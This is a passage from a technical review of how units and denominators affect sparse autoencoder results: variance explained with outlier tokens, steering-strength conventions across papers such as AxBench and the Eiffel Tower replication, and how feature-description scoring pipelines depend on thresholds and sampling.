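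Content FVU should accompany total FVU rather than replace it, because the model's predictions depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. A change can also improve one score while worsening the other. Rescaling Qwen's activations before training, to even out the variance across directions, reduced content error by 39 percent but made total error 2.4 times as large.

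### Large shares from features that cancel

Outliers also affect which features get the largest shares. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from several features that point only partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. For example, two unit decoder vectors might each have a cosine of 0.1 with PC1, with their remaining components pointing in opposite directions. Both features then need an activation of 5 to produce a combined contribution of length 1 along PC1. Removing either leaves a squared error of 25, so each has a contribution share and a removal share of 2,500 percent. Each has a solo share of −2,400 percent, and averaging over orders gives each a sensible 50 percent.

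Delisle and Tan found this cancellation in trained SAEs. For the features most aligned with PC1, they divided the sum of the squared lengths of the features' separate contributions outside PC1 by the squared length of their combined contribution there. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B and 457 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of features.

There are many such combinations, and each training run can find a different one. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, SAE-like networks that reconstruct two sets of activations with one set of features. They ranked features by how much the squared error rose when each was removed, which is the removal share before dividing by V. Only 3 to 4 percent of the top 50 features had a close match in another run. When they handled PC1 separately, 83 to 93 percent did. A large variance share is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs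 to the model rather than to one training run. Changing the denominator doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking within an SAE unchanged.

### How to state the denominator

A reported share of variance explained needs a description of the text and tokens used to measure it. For a released SAE for Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.024 on 128-token passages and 0.119 on 2,049-token passages, where outliers are a smaller share of the tokens. Content FVU was 0.19 on the shorter passages and 0.18 on the longer ones. The kind of text may also matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.53 for a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B on short task prompts. Delisle and Tan measured 0.17 to 0.29 at that layer on Wikipedia text, though the SAEs may differ in width and sparsity.

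Excluding outliers can raise or lower FVU. SAEs trained on outliers usually reconstruct them well, which lowers total FVU. The Qwen Scope SAEs for Qwen3 8B were trained on data without extreme activations, and one at layer 7 has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens. Excluding the 0.8 percent of tokens with the longest vectors reduces it to 0.24. At layer 18, the same exclusion raises FVU from 0.23 to 0.33.

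Excluding only the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Cagnetta and Acevedo use a more reliable rule, excluding tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median. The rule removed less than 1 percent of tokens in each of their five models.

The ratio of content FVU to total FVU also depends on the scale of the activations. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it is 10.9 in the model's original scale but only 1.03 after normalising each token's activations.

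A complete statement of the denominator might read: "variance about the mean at layer 12, in the model's original scale, over one million tokens of web text in 1,024-token passages, excluding tokens above 20 times the median squared length". The value of V and PC1's share of it should follow, along with the feature's firing rate p and the type of share. From a contribution share measured from a fixed baseline, readers can then recover the feature's typical contribution size when active:

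√(share × V / p)

For the feature in the table above with a share of 0.04 percent and a firing rate of 1 percent, this gives √(0.0004 × 10,000 / 0.01) = 20.

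## Comparing steering strengths across experiments

A paper may state its steering strength as a raw coefficient, a multiple of the feature's maximum activation or a fraction of the residual-stream norm. Converting a multiple of the maximum into a norm fraction takes one ratio. Let k be the multiple, M the feature's maximum activation in the model's original scale, ‖d‖ the length of its decoder vector and N the length of the residual-stream vector. Then:

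norm fraction = k × M‖d‖ / N

If the decoder vector has length 1, the ratio is M/N. Dividing a norm fraction by this ratio converts it back. The ratio has the problems of both units, because M grows with the size of the reference dataset and a few outlier tokens can inflate N. If outliers double the measured N, every norm fraction calculated from it halves.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

A 2025 attempt to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on an open model reports all the numbers needed for the conversion. The experimenter steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by adding the unit decoder vector of a feature that responds to the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. The feature's maximum activation in its reference data was 4.77. On a short passage from *Moby Dick*, the length of the residual-stream vector at each layer roughly equaled the layer number, so N was about 15 and M/N about 0.32.

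Trying a few coefficients by hand already showed how narrow the useful range was:

| Coefficient | × maximum | Norm fraction | Asked "Who are you?" | Asked for business ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.53 | Poses as a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Repetitive gibberish | Clearly mentions the tower |

Above a coefficient of 20, which is 4.2 times the maximum and 1.3 norms, the model almost always produced gibberish.

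The experimenter then ran a sweep of coefficients with 50 prompts. A second language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. At low coefficients the model behaved as if unsteered. At around half the norm it began to mention the tower, and its answers abruptly got worse. At higher coefficients it repeated the letter E and no longer mentioned the tower.

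The write-up describes the best coefficient both as about half the norm and as about twice the maximum. Both figures are rough, since half the norm is 7.5 (1.6 times the maximum) and twice the maximum is 9.5 (0.64 norms). Anthropic's usual 5 to 10 times the maximum would be a coefficient of 24 to 48 here (1.6 to 3.2 norms). These coefficients are at least 2.5 times the best setting and well inside the range where the output broke down.

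Multiples of 5 to 10 times the maximum may have worked on Claude 3 Sonnet because the steered features had small maximum activations relative to the norm. If about half the norm is also the best setting there, these multiples would suit features with an M/N between 0.05 and 0.1, at most a third of the Eiffel Tower feature's ratio. Claude may also tolerate larger norm fractions because it is a bigger model. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart because Anthropic has not published the model's architecture. The reference datasets are probably not the reason, because taking maxima over the SAE's whole training set should have made Anthropic's pushes stronger.

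Even the best coefficient worked poorly. On 400 prompts, it averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall score of 0.44. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when told to mention the tower in every answer. Steering did poorly partly because the right strength differs between prompts, as the table shows for 8 and 11, and changing the unit cannot fix that.

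The usable range also depends on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 and penalising repeated tokens made the steered text more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. The same steering vector, applied to the same model at the same strength, can therefore produce fluent text in one paper and broken text in another.

The experimenter also steered up to eight Eiffel Tower features at once, in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and divided each coefficient by its layer number, which in this model is roughly the norm, so that one search range would suit every layer. Steering several features worked only marginally better than steering one. Templeton and colleagues had suspected that features need high multiples because researchers steer only one at a time. If so, steering several related features should have helped more. This is weak evidence against their explanation,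 because the eight features may largely duplicate one another and the scores were too noisy for a reliable search in eight dimensions.

### AxBench and its grid of factors

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Its coefficient is a steering factor times a maximum activation. The researchers took the maximum from Neuronpedia for SAE features and measured it on their own evaluation data for other methods. For each concept, they tried 14 factors and generated answers to ten instructions at each one. They chose the best factor on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. The Eiffel Tower experiment later borrowed this scoring method.

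| Method | Source of maximum | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | Evaluation data | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, adding | Neuronpedia | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, adding | Evaluation data | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
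| SAE, clamping | Neuronpedia | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

Taking the SAE maxima from the evaluation data instead of Neuronpedia lowered the mean score only from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the source of a maximum is unimportant, because Wu and colleagues chose the best factor separately for each concept from a wide grid. The factors they list for their clamping run range from 0.4 to 100, so doubling a feature's maximum mostly just halves its best factor.

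For the same reason, AxBench provides little evidence about which unit is best. It compares methods at strengths tuned to each concept, and a good unit makes such tuning unnecessary. A direct test would steer every feature at one fixed multiple of the maximum, then at one fixed fraction of the norm, and measure how far each score falls below the tuned score.

Equal factors also mean different things for different methods. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, but a difference-in-means direction has a projection on every token, part of which can be the same regardless of topic. If every token has a baseline projection of 50 and the concept adds 10, the maximum is 60, so a factor of 1 moves the state six times as far as the concept does.

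In some of the sample answers, a small change in the factor can change the result a lot. For a concept about enjoyable experiences in Gemma 2 9B, the SAE example uses a factor of 4. ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, produces a reasonable answer at a factor of 1. At 0.2 the concept is missing, and at 1.2 the text is fluent but no longer addresses the question. A grid that skipped from 0.8 to 1.2 would have missed the factor that worked.

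### Clamping and adding disagree between experiments

In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping the feature at the best coefficient produced more mentions of the tower than adding did, without making the answers less fluent. On Gemma 2, Wu and colleagues found that clamping scored about half as well as adding. The gap was much larger on the 2B model than on the 9B model.

If the clamping target equals the adding coefficient, clamping should never push the state further along the feature than adding does, because the clamping push is the target minus the current activation, and an SAE activation cannot be negative. Suppose both are 9 and the model has just written about the tower, so the feature is already at 4.77. Clamping holds it at 9, whereas adding brings the total to 13.8, about 0.9 of the norm. Clamping ought therefore to protect fluency, but it improved the number of mentions and left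 fluency unchanged.

The write-up suggests that other parts of the model suppress the feature and that clamping overrides them. Ordinary clamping could not override them by pushing harder than adding does, because suppression can only lower the activation to zero, and at zero the two methods push equally far. To push harder, clamping would have to set the state's projection on the decoder vector, which can be negative.

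The clamping formula printed in AxBench could explain its opposite result. The formula leaves out the encoder's bias and activation function, so the quantity it subtracts can be a large negative number. If the code does the same, a target of 20 on a token where the encoder's product is −60 gives a push of 80 instead of 20. That would fit another result that AxBench reports but does not explain, that small clamping factors changed the model's answers in much the same way as large ones. Under ordinary clamping, a small factor barely changes an inactive feature.

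### How much of a later gain could come from the strengths

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, their steered features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the two 9B layers, three to four times as much as the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a clamping value between 100 and 575 for each feature, and also changed how features were selected and labeled. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best 50 matches. They used these tags, such as "baseball", as labels instead of machine-written descriptions.

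Wu and colleagues state that they selected the steering factor in AxBench independently for every concept, and they plot how the selected factors vary. Jørgensen and Hansen misread AxBench as using one strength for all features. Both papers tuned the strength for each feature, so this tuning cannot account for the gain.

The grids still differ in spacing. A Gemma Scope activation is a distance in the residual stream, so AxBench's factors convert directly into clamping targets once the feature's maximum is known:

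| Feature's maximum | AxBench targets between 100 and 575 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 200, 400 | 3 |
| 50 | 100, 150, 200, 300, 400, 500 | 6 |
| 100 | 120, 160, 200, 300, 400 | 5 |

Jørgensen and Hansen space their 20 values in this interval 25 apart. AxBench's factors also give strengths in the interval, but with larger gaps. For each of these three maxima, no factor gives a strength between 310 and 390, so AxBench would miss a feature that works only in that range. The useful range for the Eiffel Tower feature was narrow, so the finer spacing probably helped.

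The number of answers used to choose each factor may matter more than the spacing. The lowest nonzero score for an answer is 1, so a mean of 0.165 implies that at most 16.5 percent of the SAE answers scored above zero. If a concept's best factor succeeds on 15 percent of answers, all five answers used to choose it score zero 44 percent of the time, and it then scores no better than a factor that never succeeds. The reply splits 20 answers into four parts, chooses on three of them and tests on the fourth. With 15 answers, the chance of seeing only zeros falls to 9 percent. AxBench's small samples would lower the scores of every method with a tuned factor, including difference in means, without obviously favouring one method.

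The reply's controls suggest that features and labels account for much of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the steering with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, and the new pipeline did better. If that rerun used the same 20 clamping values, which the paper does not state explicitly, the grid cannot explain the difference. The pipeline's features also beat random ones when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of features helps by itself. Prompting, which has no strength to tune, also improved with the new labels, so simple tags evidently make the task easier for any method.

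The same pipeline did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. The paper does not state which clamping values it used for Llama, but the Gemma values would have been far too large. If the norm is about 15, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a target of 100 is nearly 7 times the norm and a target of 575 is 38 times the norm.

### One strength for every feature

The choice of unit matters most when researchers want one setting for all features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared three ways of setting steering strength on Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The first adds the same coefficient everywhere. The second multiplies the coefficient by the root mean square (RMS) of the residual stream's entries. The third sets the strength so that the value entering the feature's activation function rises by a target amount. A language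 model then rated from 1 to 5 how steering changed the text's relation to the feature's description, with 3 meaning no change.

Scaling by the RMS gave the best average rating, but a fixed coefficient often produced more ratings of 4 or 5, which indicate a clear change in the output. Both can be true at once. For example, ten outputs rated one 5 and nine 3s average 3.2, while ten rated two 4s, five 3s and three 2s average only 2.9 but include twice as many clear changes. Jedryszek and Crook report this ranking in a single paragraph without scores, so it is weak evidence for preferring any unit. They used a fixed coefficient of 5 for their main experiments.

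An RMS-scaled coefficient converts easily to a norm fraction. A vector with D entries has an RMS of its length divided by √D, so:

norm fraction = RMS-scaled coefficient / √D

Pythia 70M has D = 512, so a coefficient of 5 is 0.22 norms. In a model with D = 4,096, the same coefficient is 0.08 norms. The same RMS-scaled coefficient therefore steers a wider model less, relative to the norm.

Raising a feature's input by a target amount δ takes a coefficient of δ / (e · d), where e is the encoder row and d the decoder vector. For δ = 5, the coefficient is 5.6 if e · d is 0.9 and 10 if it is 0.5. This method steers most strongly along features whose encoder and decoder point in different directions, though nothing suggests that these features need more steering. The target is also in raw activation units, so the same δ gives a different amount of steering if the encoder is scaled up and the decoder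 is scaled down to match.

In the main experiments, adding a penalty on the SAE's weights during training raised the share of successful steering attempts from 6.3 to 13.0 percent at the same steering strength, counting only features with a valid description. Both SAEs have decoder vectors of length 1 and both runs used a coefficient of 5, so the added vectors had the same length and the improvement must come from their directions.

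### The smallest coefficient that changes behaviour

None of these units measures what steering does to the output. An alternative is to define a feature's strength by its effect, and *Look Before You Steer* does so with the smallest coefficient that raises the rate of refusals by 10 percentage points. It tests each feature on 100 safety-related prompts with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20:

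| Model and layer | Features | Never reached threshold | Mean coefficient | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3.39 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3.84 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 4.25 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 4.83 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | 6.11 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 6.71 | 5 |

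The means and medians exclude features that never reached the threshold, so they understate the difficulty when many features fail. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, only 54 of 100 features reached the threshold. The median of all 100 would rank about 50th, near the hardest of those 54, so the true median is probably well above the 5 in the table.

Dividing a feature's steering coefficient by its threshold gives a ratio that equals 1 at the point where behaviour changes noticeably. The ratio does not depend on the scale of the SAE or the length of the residual stream vectors, but it applies only to one behaviour, one set of prompts and one way of detecting the behaviour. The detector used here looks for stock phrases and finds only 57.5 percent of refusals. If it misses the same share at every strength, the true refusal rate has to rise by about 17 points for the measured rate to rise by 10, so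 every threshold in the table is too high.

The results also depend on how large an increase in refusals is required. For a wider SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 3 percent of features fail to raise refusals by 5 points and 30 percent fail to raise them by 20. The coarse grid also rounds thresholds up, so a feature that needs 3.1 is assigned 5. In the first row of the table, 87 of the 88 successful features have a threshold of 2, 3 or 5.

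An output threshold is also hard to apply to another experiment if the coefficient has no clear unit. The formula in *Look Before You Steer* adds the coefficient times the decoder vector, but the paper's discussion of deep layers implies that the added vector is also multiplied by the layer's norm. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, where the norm is about 75, a median coefficient of 3 equals 0.04 norms according to the formula and 3 norms according to the discussion. Three norms is more than twice the level at which the Eiffel Tower model reliably broke down.

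Finding the threshold takes a full sweep for every feature, so a way to predict it with less computation would be valuable. Crowding among decoder vectors helps a little. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the features with the closest neighbours tended to have the lowest thresholds, with a rank correlation of −0.55. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict the order of thresholds among the features that responded to steering. Even on Gemma, regressions on crowding and co-activation measures explained almost none of the variation in the coefficients, so researchers can use crowding to decide which features to try first but not how strongly to steer them.

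### Why the best strength depends on the prompt

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, first released in February 2026, derives the effect of the coefficient from a much simplified language model. Each context has its own freely learned vector, and one linear map turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The steering vector is the average vector for contexts that express a concept minus the average for contexts that do not. If p(z) is the probability of token z before steering, its probability afterwards is proportional to:

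p(z) × exp(αL(z))

Here L(z) is token z's average log probability after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability as long as its L(z) is above the average L(z) of the tokens the steered model would produce. Stronger steering also raises that average, so most tokens that initially gain probability later peak and decline. Only the tokens with the highest L(z) keep gaining.

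Take three tokens with L of 2, 1 and 0:

| α | Token with L = 2 | Token with L = 1 | Token with L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% |

The middle token peaks at α = 2.25. If another prompt raises the first token's initial probability from 1 percent to 10 percent and gives the last token 81 percent, the middle token peaks at α = 1.05 with the same model and steering vector. The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature also depended on the prompt. It was 8 for one prompt and 11 for another, so no fixed strength is best for every prompt.

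The total probability of the target concept, by contrast, keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. The cost of steering follows a different law. For small coefficients, the model's prediction loss rises by about:

½ × α² × (average variance of L)

Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the increase in loss. Researchers could also use the formula to define an output-based unit, α times the square root of that average variance. In the simplified model, a strength of 0.2 in this unit raises the loss by about 0.02 per token for any steering vector, whatever its length. Researchers could estimate the same quantity in a real model by steering weakly and measuring the loss on ordinary text.

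Because of the quadratic law, every steering vector does little damage within some range around zero. Finding such a range for many features is therefore no evidence for a unit unless the ranges also end at similar strengths when measured in that unit.

Experiments on eleven language models and twelve concepts mostly agree with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around a coefficient of zero and levelled off at very large coefficients as the output stopped depending on the prompt. The concept's presence in sampled answers usually followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the curve dipped. The paper recommends finding the strength at which the output collapses, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the extra loss within a fixed limit.

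The paper's theory covers differences of means, and the paper leaves SAE features to future work. But in the simplified model, the same reasoning works for any vector. Steering with a decoder vector d also changes each token's score in proportion to α, and the change per unit of α replaces L(z). The paper does not test whether the law holds as well for SAE features in real models.

### Predicting large pushes from small ones

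If the effect of steering grew in proportion to the coefficient, researchers could calculate the coefficient they need instead of sweeping over a range of values. They would compute the gradient g of the output along the decoder vector, which takes one backward pass per prompt, and divide the target effect by g. With g = 0.02 and a target effect of 0.1, the coefficient would be 5.

Guo and colleagues tested in October 2026 how well the gradient predicts the effects of pushes of different sizes, using the log probability of the correct answer as the output. For pushes of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of actual to predicted effect across 380 pairs of feature and task was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. For pushes equal to the maximum activation, the gradient still gave the right direction for nearly all pairs, but at five times the maximum, most of its predictions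 were far off.

These results probably overstate somewhat how accurately the gradient predicts steering effects, because Guo and colleagues pushed in both directions and took half the difference between the two effects. This cancels any curvature that is the same on both sides. Suppose a push of size s changes the output by s + 0.5s². At s = 1, the positive push gives 1.5 and the negative push gives −0.5. Half the difference is 1, as the gradient predicts, but steering only in the positive direction gives 50 percent more than that.

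The gradient is also useful for choosing a feature. With steering strength set to one times the maximum, Guo and colleagues checked which candidate feature had the largest effect in each of 28 model-task combinations. The gradient correctly predicted that feature in 16 combinations, compared with 3 for the statistical importance test that had been used to select the candidates.

Effects on the output also need a unit. Guo and colleagues divide log probabilities by their standard deviation within each task, which puts tasks on one scale but hides how much the probability changes. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations raises the answer's probability by 5 percent in a task where the standard deviation is 0.5, and by 22 percent in a task where it is 2.

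The gradient is a poor guide to the coefficient at the strengths that SAE steering typically uses. The best setting for the Eiffel Tower feature was about twice its maximum activation, between the strength where the predictions were accurate and the strength where most of them failed. The test also covers only steering at the last token of the prompt and its effect on a short, known answer. Steering a long answer changes every token the model writes, and each changed token alters the context for the next.

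## Effects on interpretability scores and dashboards

To choose a feature to steer, researchers need to know what it represents. They usually rely on a description that a language model writes after reading passages on which the feature is active. An interpretability score measures how well the description predicts the feature's activations. Units affect both the description and the score, because researchers have to decide which activations to show the language model and which of them count as strong.

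### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard pipeline. They used it on neurons, the individual units inside a model, and researchers later applied it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large amount of text and choose passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a description of what the feature responds to.
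3. Give only the description to another model, the simulator, which predicts the feature's activation on each token of other passages.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version. This version searches 50,000 text fragments for the 20 with the highest activations and shows five of them to GPT-4, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 then simulates the feature on five more high-activation fragments and five random ones.

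This procedure uses several units. Choosing the top 20 fragments requires only ranks, while the scale from 0 to 10 expresses each activation as a rounded fraction of the maximum. The final correlation depends on the relative spacing of the predictions but not on their scale.

### Rounding to a scale of 0 to 10

The scale comes from Bills and colleagues. According to EleutherAI, an AI research group, they gave the explainer a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation. Whole numbers keep such a list short and easy to read, but most activations end up at the bottom of the scale. If activations are exponentially distributed with mean m and the maximum is 10m, each step on the scale is m wide:

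| Number shown | Activation | Share of active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.5m | 39% |
| 1 | 0.5m to 1.5m | 38% |
| 2 | 1.5m to 2.5m | 14% |
| 3 | 2.5m to 3.5m | 5% |
| 4 | 3.5m to 4.5m | 2% |
| 5 to 10 | above 4.5m | 1% |

About 78 percent of active tokens round to 0 or 1, and 39 percent look the same as tokens on which the feature is inactive.

The effect on the score is smaller than it appears from the table. A simulator that predicted the correct whole number on every active token would have a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations, because large values dominate the correlation. Outliers lower the score more. If a single garbled string raises the maximum to 40m, each step becomes 4m wide and 86 percent of active tokens round to 0. The correlation over the remaining tokens then falls to 0.81, even though the simulator still predicts every whole number correctly.

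### Linear, rank and on-off scores

The usual score is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that multiplying all predictions by a positive constant or shifting them by the same amount does not change this score. Other transformations can change it even when they preserve the order. Suppose four tokens have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 2 and 3. The Pearson correlation is 0.875, and doubling every prediction does not change it. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, is 1.

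The choice of correlation measure can change which simulator scores higher. Chen compared GPT-4's published predictions for 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL with those of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options. Jev had the higher Pearson correlation (0.197 against 0.160), but GPT-4 had a slightly higher Spearman correlation (0.083 against 0.074). The Spearman difference was just short of statistical significance.

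Spearman correlation has a further problem with SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. Consider a predictor that knows whether a feature is active but not how strongly. Let p be the share of active tokens in the test text, and κ the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. The predictor's scores are:

Pearson = √((1 − p) / (1 − p + κ²))

Spearman = √((1 − p) / (1 − p + p²/3))

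The second formula assumes that no two active values are equal. With exponential activations, κ is 1. If the feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, the on-off predictor has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 and a Spearman correlation above 0.9999. Spearman correlation therefore hardly tests whether a description predicts strength unless it is calculated over active tokens only.

Some scores are designed to exclude activation strength. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues argue that a description should separate active from inactive text, because an on-off predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance. By the Pearson formula, such a predictor captures about 1/(1 + κ²) of a rare feature's variance, where κ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. This fraction is more than half only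 if κ is below 1, and it equals half for exponential activations.

Paulo and colleagues introduced four scores that treat activation as on or off, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses the description to judge whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. However, the human raters judged how well a description fitted the text, so this comparison doesn't test whether descriptions predict how strongly a feature activates.

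A good simulation score also doesn't guarantee that a description accurately predicts whether a neuron activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested this with Bills and colleagues' descriptions. Even for the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, the descriptions were far from accurate. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures for this reason, and reports that methods based on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

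*SAEExplainer* (2026) avoids units almost entirely. To test a feature's description, a language model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group has the higher mean activation. Rescaling the feature can't change the result, but means of 0.02 and 0.01 pass just as means of 20 and 0 do.

### Top examples, equal bands and deciles

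The choice of passages affects scores more than rounding does. Researchers can take the strongest activations, sample from equal-width bands between zero and the maximum, or sample from deciles, which each contain a tenth of the active tokens. For 10,000 active tokens with exponential activations and a maximum of 10m, the bands and deciles look like this:

| Group | Equal-width band | Tokens in band | Decile | Tokens in decile |
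|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1m | 6,321 | 0 to 0.11m | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1m to 2m | 2,325 | 0.11m to 0.22m | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2m to 3m | 855 | 0.22m to 0.36m | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3m to 4m | 315 | 0.36m to 0.51m | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4m to 5m | 116 | 0.51m to 0.69m | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5m to 6m | 43 | 0.69m to 0.92m | 1,000 |
| 7 | 6m to 7m | 16 | 0.92m to 1.2m | 1,000 |
| 8 | 7m to 8m | 6 | 1.2m to 1.6m | 1,000 |
| 9 | 8m to 9m | 2 | 1.6m to 2.3m | 1,000 |
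| 10 | 9m to 10m | 1 | 2.3m to 10m | 1,000 |

The lowest six deciles fit inside the first band, while the top decile starts at 2.3m and covers more than three quarters of the range. Taking the same number of passages from every band means that half the sample comes from the few activations above 5m. This may also be impossible, because the top band contains about one token.

Feature descriptions tend to fit strong activations better than weak ones. Templeton and colleagues found this when they had a Claude model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features. For example, the transit infrastructure feature activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The team chose features with simple descriptions to make the ratings more reliable, so a typical feature's description may fit even less well as activations weaken.

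To see the effect on a score, suppose a description fits 95 percent of tokens above 3m, 60 percent of those between m and 3m, and 30 percent of those below m:

| Tokens in the test | Share that fits the description |
|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 95% |
| Equal numbers from ten equal-width bands | 82% |
| Equal numbers from ten deciles | 43% |

The feature and the description are the same in every row.

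Correlations rise in the same way. The strongest 20 of 10,000 exponential activations average 7.2m with a standard deviation of about m, so κ is 0.14. If each occurs on the only active token in a long passage, an on-off predictor's Pearson correlation with the true activations is 0.99. On passages with randomly chosen active tokens, its correlation is 0.71.

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects descriptions of more than 500 features. They showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens, taken from the top activations, at random from all active passages, or from deciles. They scored every description on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each decile. Descriptions from top activations were more concise and caused fewer false alarms on inactive passages, but they missed more of the weak activations and had lower average scores. Paulo and colleagues note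 that testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this weakness.

Random and decile sampling gave very similar scores, which is unsurprising because a random sample of active passages contains about a tenth from each decile. Sampling across the whole range also produced some descriptions that were too broad to be useful.

Every method has few examples to work with when a feature is rare. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30 percent of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B activated at most 200 times, and half of those never activated. A feature with 200 active tokens has 20 per decile, which is barely enough for ten test passages and four to show the explainer.

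Papers from 2026 still differ on which activation strengths to sample. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four activation-strength quantiles for features of Gemma 2 9B. The examples come from Neuronpedia, so even the lowest quantile would be fairly strong if the site stores mostly strong activations. *ScopeSAE* has GPT-4o score 100 features using only their top-activating passages, and it draws those features from a pool that has passed an activation threshold. Its scores therefore describe the strongest activations of features that passed the threshold.

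Mixing top and random passages, as in the original pipeline, lets a simulator score well by identifying the active passages, even if it can't identify the active tokens within them. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a predictor given only each passage's true mean activation would score 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Differences between passages accounted for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4.

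### Two thresholds in one fuzzing test

On-off scores still involve a choice of units, because they need a rule for which tokens count as active. Chen reconstructed the rule for Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores from the site's code. In an active passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's maximum. An activation of 2 is therefore marked in a passage that peaks at 5, where the threshold is 1.5, but not in one that peaks at 10, where the threshold is 3.

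Inactive passages have no activations to compare with a threshold, so the code marks tokens at random positions. The number of marks is the average number of tokens with nonzero activations in the active passages, rounded up, including tokens below the threshold. Inactive passages therefore get more marks than active ones, averaging 3.6 versus 1.9 for a GPT-2 SAE and 19.9 versus 9.2 for a Gemma 2 SAE.

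The mismatch gives away the answer. Chen tested a rule that counts marks and never reads the description. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive passages, so guessing scores 0.5:

| SAE | Language model scorers | Counting marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.838 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.794 | 0.981 |

The position of the marks is another clue. For GPT-2, 91 percent of the active passages have their strongest activation on the middle token, and checking whether that token is marked gives an accuracy of 0.979. The language models rarely followed this clue in the few passages where it was wrong. It is unclear whether they use the number of marks. Chen doesn't show that the published scores rank features wrongly, but a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description scores higher.

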